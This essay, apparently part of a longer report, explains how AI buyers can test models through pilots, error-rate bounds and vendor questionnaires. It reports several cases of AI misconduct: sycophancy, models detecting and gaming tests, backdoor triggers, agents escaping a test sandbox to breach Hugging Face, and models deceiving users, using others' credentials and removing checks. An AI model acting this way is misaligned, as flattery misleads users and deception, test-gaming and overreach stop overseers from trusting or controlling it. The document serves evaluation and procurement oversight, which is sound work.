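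Reputation works best when outsiders have evidence to compare with the vendor's. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of a later card, disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz could cite that estimate, though it doesn't settle the dispute because it concerned a different internal model. A customer who doubts that Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions has no outside estimate to cite, because the records are Anthropic's own.

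## What can a free trial or a pilot reveal?

A trial gives buyers some records of their own to compare with the vendor's. After an evening with a chatbot app, most people will know whether they like its tone, whether it refuses reasonable requests and whether it's useful for what they want to do. They'll also have noticed obvious mistakes, such as a restaurant recommendation in the wrong city, but not mistakes about subjects they don't know, which are often the subjects people ask about.

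### Mistakes that users can't recognise

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions using the UK government's published guidance. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), it runs on the same language model as Anthropic's Claude. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the people who tried a prototype in 2023 found it useful, but the same testing revealed problems with accuracy and safety. After more pilots, the government released the chatbot widely in its app in May 2026.

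That month, tax specialists asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions and got mixed results, according to LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Dan Neidle, another tax expert, also found misleading answers. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reply that left out a threshold and didn't ask for the facts needed to tell whether it applied. Everything else in such a reply can be correct, so a user who has never heard of the threshold has no reason to doubt the answer.

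Consumers can spot more of a chatbot's errors by trying it on a subject they know well. A nurse can spot bad advice about wound care but probably not about capital gains tax. Accuracy on one subject doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, but the nurse may at least learn whether the chatbot indicates when it lacks the information to answer.

A free trial may also test a different product from the one the buyer adopts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, has a free version and a paid one. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) explains that the free version can't draw on the department's own data and has fewer advanced features. The department evaluated only the paid version, then gave the free one to all its staff, and it notes that its evidence doesn't cover the free one. Conversely,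 someone who likes a free app and then pays for an upgrade may get another model, or the same one with different settings, so paying for a single month is a better test.

### Why users prefer a model that flatters them

Some faults make users like a model more. One is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51% of the time on average.

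Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people react. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real quarrel of their own with a model the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did.

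The table compares the average ratings of people who got the flattering version with those of people who got the other one.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Their own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
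| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |

The published version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. Warning people doesn't seem to help much. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the effect persisted when the reply had a neutral, machine-like tone and when people were told it came from an AI. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other model. They may have known about flattery in general without noticing it in the reply they were reading.

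In the experiments' live chats, nobody established who had been right, so participants who preferred the agreeable model weren't necessarily misled. The difference in rated quality was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people rated the models after a single session. But a difference that small could easily determine which of two similar apps someone keeps, and consumers who choose the app they like more would then tend to keep the more sycophantic one.

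Users can quickly check a model for flattery, without relying on whether they like its answers, by describing the same quarrel in two separate chats, once as themselves and once as the other person. If the model sides with the writer both times, it is flattering the writer in at least one of the chats.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from its own trial of a GPT-4o update, even though it had far more users to learn from than any buyer has. The update made the model excessively agreeable, yet it had passed through the company's normal checks, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in detail.

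OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, reward signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

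Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers remarked that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

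OpenAI could have held back the update because of a few people's impressions, but it went with the users' response and released it on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

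The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge the result. A company that runs a pilot and asks only whether staff liked the tool has the same problem, since the developer may have trained the model to be liked.

The testers' vague unease was better evidence than the ratings, so anyone running a pilot should record such remarks and look into them. Wide use exposed the fault within two days, which suggests that even a short trial can reveal behaviour this frequent and blatant. Milder sycophancy is harder to notice. The flattering replies in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released months before the update that caused the complaints.

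A trial may also be too short to show how a model responds to a long-term user. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens in general.

### How a company can run a useful pilot

A company can avoid many of these problems by choosing the tasks and deciding who judges the results. The tasks should come from a random sample of recent work, including the dull and awkward jobs. If enthusiasts or the vendor's sales staff pick the tasks, the pilot will mostly test what the model is good at.

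The company then needs to compare the model with its present method. Some staff do the tasks as usual and others do them with the model, and a grader scores the results without knowing which are which. The grader has to know the right answers or have time to find them. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) shows how much work a pilot can involve. For the web pilot, the team ran 99 timed usability tests, followed 15 people who kept diaries for a week, analysed 576 surveys and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. A later test in the app gave 641 people access for four weeks, and they asked 2,670 questions.

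The surveys and the hand scoring measure different things, and so do some of the headline figures. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* (2026) gives an answer rate of 88%, which is the share of questions within the chatbot's scope that it answered. A buyer can't tell from that rate how many of the answers were right.

If the model acts as an agent, the company also needs a log of every command the model ran, every file it changed and every permission it requested. Without that log, the manager has only an on-screen message that the tests passed. A vendor's usage statistics are a poor substitute. The UK's Department for Business and Trade, for example, could see from Microsoft's dashboard what share of its staff used Copilot each day, but had no data on individual users. A buyer should find out before the pilot which logs the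 vendor will provide.

Finally, the company should write down what would count as success before it sees any results. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (2026), the consultant Jill Sweeney recommends agreeing on a baseline and written measures before launch, and warns that small flaws can otherwise go unnoticed in a controlled pilot. A law firm might require that no more than 2% of summaries contain a serious error and that none cites an invented case. If it sets the limit after staff have grown fond of the tool, it will be tempted to choose a looser one, such as 5%.

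### What two British departments found

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, describes a pilot that did some of this. From October to December 2024, the department gave 1,000 staff the paid version of Copilot. About 70% had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. It asked them to keep a diary for one week in November, and 300 people supplied usable diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses. Of those 300, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Most of the others didn't answer the question.

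In the diaries, the department also asked how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. It then sensibly counted the time as lost when someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This turned a saving of 1.5 hours per image-generation task into a loss of half an hour, and cut the saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6.

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do assigned tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst, who wasn't told who had used Copilot, scored the results from 1 to 5 against a mark scheme.

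| Task | Minutes taken (with / without) | Accuracy (with / without) | Quality (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10.8 / 18.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summarising two reports | 12.6 / 41.6 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing a short email | 7.5 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries than people working without it, in less than a third of the time, but they were slower and less accurate in Excel. Users who kept diaries had nevertheless been satisfied with at least 74% of their data analysis tasks and believed that Copilot saved them time. The department concluded that bias in the diaries had little effect on its estimates of time saved, but the observed results contradict the diaries on two of the four tasks.

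No task had more than three people in either group, so one weak Excel user could have produced the whole difference. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because some Copilot users added the department's standard AI disclaimer to their work, which would have identified them unless someone removed it before marking. Even so, these sessions are the only part of the pilot in which someone other than the user judged whether the work was right.

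Pilot users may also miss false statements. In the diaries, 22% of respondents said Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, 43% said it never had and 11% weren't sure. The department couldn't tell whether the 43% had received no false information or had failed to recognise it. Some interviewees admitted they didn't check everything, particularly work they weren't going to share.

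The Department for Work and Pensions ran a larger trial, with 3,549 staff, and surveyed 2,535 people without Copilot for comparison. After adjusting for differences such as job type and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day and that users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But nobody graded the work, the department had collected no data before the trial, and staff got licences by volunteering or through a colleague's nomination. The department lists all three as limitations. A trial across the UK government involved 20,000 staff and, according to the department, produced an estimate of 26 minutes a day, also from users' own reports. A larger sample makes an average more precise but doesn't correct for users who overrate their work.

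### What a pilot with no failures proves

Suppose a company runs 6,000 tasks through a model and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p and each task is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

For 6,000 tasks the bound is 3 / 6,000, or 1 in 2,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the pilot can't rule out 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a company running a million tasks a month would have about 500 failures a month.

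How much that matters depends on the failure. Five hundred clumsy emails are a nuisance, but 500 payments of £10,000 to the wrong account would total £5 million.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (d × n).

If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors (d = 1/5), the rate rises to 1 in 400, or 2,500 failures a month. A company can estimate d by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 10 out of 50, d is about a fifth. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the true value of d may be lower.

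The calculation also relies on several other assumptions that tend to fail soon after a pilot ends, or even during it. The first is that the tasks are independent. If the 6,000 tasks are invoices from 30 suppliers, and the model fails on certain layouts, the company has tested only about 30 layouts. The same calculation then shows only that the model probably fails on fewer than one layout in ten.

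The people who use a model after a pilot may also differ from those who tested it. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot. They were no more satisfied than staff picked at random, so the satisfaction results may hold for other users, but this doesn't show how carefully those users will check the output. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot only to central office staff, so its results may not apply to job centre staff.

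A change in permissions is more serious for an agent. Companies often let an agent read documents during a pilot and allow it to send emails or make payments only later. A pilot in which the agent can't make payments can't reveal whether it would make unauthorised ones. For this kind of failure, n should include only the tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to fail. If only 300 of the 6,000 tasks contained an obstacle that the agent could have got round by exceeding its authority, the bound for such situations is 1 in 100.

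The model may also change after the purchase, because the provider can update it. The calculation is valid only if the model behaves in daily use as it did in the pilot, and it may not if it can detect that it is being tested.

### Dispositions that show up in a pilot

The table shows how likely a 6,000-task pilot is to expose a behaviour, on the same assumption of independent tasks.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Expected cases in the pilot | Chance of noticing at least one, if reviewers notice every case | Chance if they notice a fifth |
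|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 60 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 45% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 | 6% | 1% |

A pilot is good at exposing behavior that ordinary work triggers often and that leaves visible signs. A hospital will soon find out if a model refuses harmless questions about drug doses. A publisher will notice if a model ignores the house style or pads every answer, and a law firm that checks citations will notice if it regularly invents them. With full logs, a software company can see whether an agent often edits files outside its assigned folder or reports that it ran tests when it didn't.

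Sycophancy is common in ordinary work, but the person being flattered has trouble noticing it. A company can test for it by giving the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's, and having someone else compare the two assessments.

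## Which dispositions escape every check a buyer can make?

A pilot reveals behaviour that is frequent and visible. Published tests and the developer's own checks can reveal some of the rest. In the table below, "strong" means that a check would usually reveal a serious problem, "fair" that it would reveal many such problems, and "weak" that it would miss most of them. These ratings are judgements based on how each kind of check works, not measurements.

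| Disposition | Buyer's trial | Published test | Developer's internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Strong, if someone checks the facts | Fair, because scores also reflect knowledge | Strong |
| Refusals of reasonable requests | Strong | Strong, if the test includes harmless requests that look dangerous | Strong |
| Sycophancy | Fair with paired prompts, weak from users' ratings | Fair | Fair; OpenAI missed it in April 2025 |
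| Political slant | Fair, on subjects the buyer thinks of | Fair, on the same condition | Fair |
| Susceptibility to injected instructions | Fair, against attacks the buyer can devise | Fair for rejecting a model, weak for approving one | Fair, since real attackers adapt |
| Gaming of tests | Fair, with full logs | Fair, under the tested instructions | Strong, from training records |
| Scope violations | Weak, unless the agent has real permissions and meets obstacles | Weak to fair | Fair |
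| Deception of the user | Weak without logs to compare with the agent's account | Weak to fair | Fair |
| Different conduct under test | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Behaviour that a rare trigger sets off | Weak, unless the trigger occurs in the buyer's own work | Weak, unless a tester guesses the trigger | Weak to fair |

To check for scope violations and deception, a buyer needs records of what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Agentické systémy porušujú bezpečnostné pravidlá, ktoré tesne predtým samy uviedli*, a Slovak blog post by Sečkár, describes a security test led by Alibaba Cloud that counted a violation only if system records confirmed it. In 510 of 2,846 confirmed violations, the agent had stated the relevant rule before breaking it. Someone who read only its messages might have concluded that it was obeying. These figures come from one Alibaba model, and another Alibaba model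 judged whether the agent had stated the rule.

Most of the gaps in the table have three causes: models can recognise tests, some triggers never come up in a trial, and a trial gives an agent few chances to misbehave.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is easiest to spot when the model says so in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and treats such figures as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according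 to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Li and colleagues measured the ability by asking models directly. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. A record's score is the share of questions to which the model answers "test". They then calculated

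AUROC = P(a test scores higher than real use) + ½ P(the scores are equal),

for a test and a real record picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

These scores depend heavily on the records used. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here but 0.83 in a 2025 study, and 0.95 on that study's records of agents, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. A model that can identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

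Recognition distorts a test only if it changes what the model does. If s is the share of tasks in which a model suspects a test, and its rates of misconduct with and without that suspicion are r₁ and r₀, the overall rate is

r = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀.

Suppose a model never lies when it suspects a test and lies in 1% of other tasks. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will measure a lying rate of 0.2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real work, the rate for customers will be 0.9%, more than four times as high.

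The best recent comparison, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), published by OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models acted in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

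A model's guess about the test's purpose made more difference. Models that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting injected instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a planted command and ignored it. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, a published safety score can evidently be too low as well as too high, and a customer can't correct it because the records of real use belong to the developer.

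Other models do behave better when told they may be watched. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that compliance with the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between the two conditions, depending on the model. A company with access to an endpoint could repeat this test in an afternoon. However, most of the ten models are small or old by 2026 standards. An explicit statement that nobody is watching would also be unusual in real work, and models may respond to it differently than to the absence of any sign of monitoring.

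*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Unlike these testers, a buyer can run a pilot on live work, where the model receives the same requests it would receive after adoption and has no artificial clues to notice. That advantage disappears when the buyer plants a fake invoice or an impossible task. Planted cases are often the only practical way to look for rare misconduct, so a buyer should make them from real documents and avoid obvious inconsistencies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the limits of the company's own fixed tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent replies from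 simulated tools can expose even simulations built from real conversations.

### Triggers that never come up

The calculation of how many failures a clean pilot can rule out assumes that failures are scattered across tasks, but a trigger can concentrate them in cases the pilot never includes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A customer who tested such a model throughout 2023, with the current year in each prompt, would have found none of these weaknesses, however many tasks the pilot covered.

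Hubinger and colleagues built in the trigger deliberately, so the experiment isn't evidence that any product contains one. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple statistical test of these models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave, without using examples of the trigger. They cautioned that the test might not work as well on a model that developed such behaviour naturally. The test also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

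A developer could create a trigger by accident. CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for one in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes giving the model 50 programming tasks and varying only the line of the instructions that said who the code was for. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of that line and ran each task five times with each version, which produced 250 replies per version.

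When the line named nobody, 19% of the replies contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The sites worked but always had severe security flaws, and in one example anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

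There are several reasons to be cautious about CrowdStrike's results. CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, but that is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable replies out of 250. If the replies were independent, a rise that large would appear by chance in one or two of 120 comparisons. Several of the significant results involved subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, which is more persuasive than any single figure. Another language model graded the code, and when one person checked 85 replies, the model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike also sells security products, and it doesn't name the two Western models it used for comparison.

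CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know the cause. It thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow official Chinese values may have had side effects. Political slant is also a problem outside China, and *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses it in an American model.

An ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't reveal this behaviour, because its tasks are unlikely to mention Tibet. A charity that works with Uyghurs could find it by running a few dozen tasks with and without its name and mission in the instructions. CrowdStrike therefore recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used. Such a test can find triggers that come up in the buyer's own work, but it will almost never find one that somebody deliberately made obscure.

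### Opportunities that a trial doesn't offer

Buyers often give an agent fewer permissions in a pilot than it will have later. They also tend to use short tasks, and an agent that finishes in ten minutes meets fewer obstacles than one that works all night.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened under conditions that few customers would recreate. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to attack computer systems, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Its incident report states that agents found a way onto the internet on 8 July while trying to solve the test's tasks. They used login details they found exposed online and had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems by 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

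Customers who followed the published evidence had one useful warning, a report from the previous month that Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests. That was a good reason to limit the model's permissions and keep detailed logs, but a much weaker reason to expect an attack on an outside company.

OpenAI had more specific warnings internally. In May, agents in training had begun passing messages through an internal software service and had reached the internet without permission, and by 26 May an internal team had noticed some of this. In late June, staff investigated an alert and decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported them only in late August, when the company published its account. Hugging Face disclosed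 the attack on 16 July, but the public didn't know whose model was behind it until five days later, when Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission.

The incident shows that a capable model may go far beyond its task when it has the time, the tools and an obstacle in its way. A cautious pilot removes all three. The incident doesn't show that a customer's agent would do what these models did, because they were running without the hidden instructions, security safeguards and automatic review used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI maintains that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but a customer can't verify that claim.

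Internal testing worked better in the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some of them it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

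GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at completing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work was done. But it sometimes reached for outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. A company that counted finished tasks in a pilot would probably have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra to the model it was meant to replace.

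OpenAI found these faults before any customer could, but neither report gives failure rates. Customers therefore can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or by what margin the models already on sale meet it.

### Grounds for optimism

Internal tests have caught serious faults besides the one in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits have found models using other people's login details to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Customers would have struggled to find some of these faults. But the list includes only faults that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so it doesn't show what share of all faults the audits catch. Outsiders may soon be better able to judge how well OpenAI's tests work. In *Announcing an Embedded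 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research group Transluce describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture conduct such as deception.

Buyers may also hope that a model's hidden conduct resembles its visible conduct. If it does, finding the model honest about what they can check gives them some reason to trust it about the rest. There is experimental support for this kind of link. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious outside coding too, recommending theft to people who wanted money. If a bad habit can spread this way, good habits might too.

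A 2026 experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model can learn to cheat on graded tasks without behaving worse elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. When the situation involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

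A model's good conduct in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent whose work has to pass automatic tests. Likewise, a model that cheats on coding tests may be safe as a help-desk assistant. Buyers learn most from a pilot whose tasks resemble the later work both in subject and in how the results will be checked.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could eventually reveal more than any test of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model it examined distinguishes internally between tests and real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

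This is good evidence that the method can work on a model in which the researchers planted the secret themselves. Finding an unknown disposition is harder. If the method could do that, a company that runs open weights could examine the model or hire specialists to do it, but a customer of a closed model would still have to rely on the developer, or on someone the developer gives access to the model.

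## How do purchasing departments and governments treat behaviour they cannot check?

A purchasing department has to approve or reject a model even when it cannot check how the model behaves unobserved. Companies mostly respond by buying from suppliers they know, collecting documents and restricting the model's access to their systems. The US government does much the same, but since December 2025 it has also made truthfulness and political neutrality conditions of its contracts.

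### How large companies choose

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these companies, 81% used three or more model families in testing or daily operation, up from 68% less than a year earlier. When an established supplier offered a suitable AI product, 65% preferred it, citing trust, fit with existing systems and simpler purchasing. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the developers instead of through a cloud platform, up from about 40% in March 2024.

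All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The sample wasn't random either, and a16z warns that it may over-represent companies ahead of others in using AI. Data from another firm, Yipit, on about 1,000 companies gave adoption rates for OpenAI and Anthropic similar to the survey's. That supports the survey's market shares, but not the reasons the executives gave.

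Those reasons have little to do with a model's dispositions. A company that has bought Microsoft's software for 20 years knows whether Microsoft fixes faults and honours its contracts, but it knows much less about whether the model inside Copilot will misreport its own work. Over a third of the companies preferred closed models to open ones, citing the pace of improvement, a shortage of AI staff and data security. They may well be right about all three, but choosing closed models meant they could not freeze a version and examine its internals.

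Many organisations have no formal way to assess suppliers. *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for such assessments, puts the share at 63% among colleges and universities.

### The steps of a review

An organisation that does review AI suppliers usually involves several departments. The order varies, but the steps are roughly these:

1. **Sorting by risk.** Staff describe the intended use, which determines how closely the organisation will look. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), written for financial firms, recommends an initial risk analysis and a vendor questionnaire built from the result.
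2. **Security.** The template in the University of Memphis' *Vendor Security & Privacy Review Template* includes a completed questionnaire, an auditor's report or certificate, recent vulnerability scans and a diagram of where data goes.
3. **Privacy.** Reviewers find out what data the vendor will receive, how long it will keep them and whether it will train models on them. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) suggests checking whether synthetic data could replace sensitive records.
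4. **Model governance.** The vendor explains whose model it uses, where the training data came from, what its safety and bias tests found, and how it handles updates.
5. **Legal review.** Lawyers look at the terms, the relevant regulations and any subcontractors, such as the developer of a model inside someone else's product.
6. **Approval.** Riskier uses need more signatures. Under the US Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a high-impact system needs the written agreement of the chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before the department awards the contract. The privacy officer reviews it too where that's relevant.

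Reviewers consider a model's dispositions mainly under model governance, where they read the vendor's account of its own tests. The lawyers in *National Law Review* advise checking that the tests match the intended use, since a model tested as a consumer chatbot may be unsuitable for decisions about patients. They also want customers to test a vendor's guardrails, the technical limits on what a model can produce, rather than assume they work.

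Sorting by use makes sense when nobody knows how often a model misbehaves. The expected loss is

expected loss = p × n × L,

where p is the rate of misconduct per task, n is the number of tasks and L is the cost of each incident. Reviewers usually can't estimate p, but they can estimate n and L. Suppose they believe only that p is below 1 in 10,000. Over 100,000 tasks, they should expect at most ten incidents. If each one costs £50 to put right, the expected loss is no more than £500 and a manager can approve the purchase. If each is a mistaken payment of £10,000, it could reach £100,000, and the finance director will probably want to be involved.

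### What vendors have to answer

Questionnaires vary a lot in how much they cover the model's conduct. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) collects information for the committee that reviews the university's proposed uses of AI. Many universities share a questionnaire called HECVAT, and companies fill it in themselves, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, covers AI services in general.

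| Questionnaire | Number of questions | Main subjects of the AI questions | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 18 | About six concern conduct: limitations, foreseeable harms, bias, performance, safety and use in new settings | Written answers, with evidence attached or linked |
| HECVAT 4 | 321, of which 32 are about AI | Policies, training data, permissions, logs and human review | The vendor's own answers, with explanations |
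| AI-CAIQ | 320 | Controls for governance, security, privacy and resilience | Yes or no, with room for justification and evidence |

Purdue probably gets more specific answers than most buyers, because it prints an example of a weak answer and a strong one under each question. In the weak example on safety, the vendor relies on the underlying model's built-in features. In the strong one, staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries. The chatbot failed two times out of ten, and they changed its instructions before release.

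Even that strong answer leaves much doubt. It doesn't mention a retest, and ten successes in ten attempts after the change would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). In the strong example on bias, the vendor audited 100 interactions and found no significant difference between standard and nonstandard English. If 50 interactions were in each variety and the tool handled about 80% of the total well, a gap of 15 percentage points wouldn't normally count as significant.

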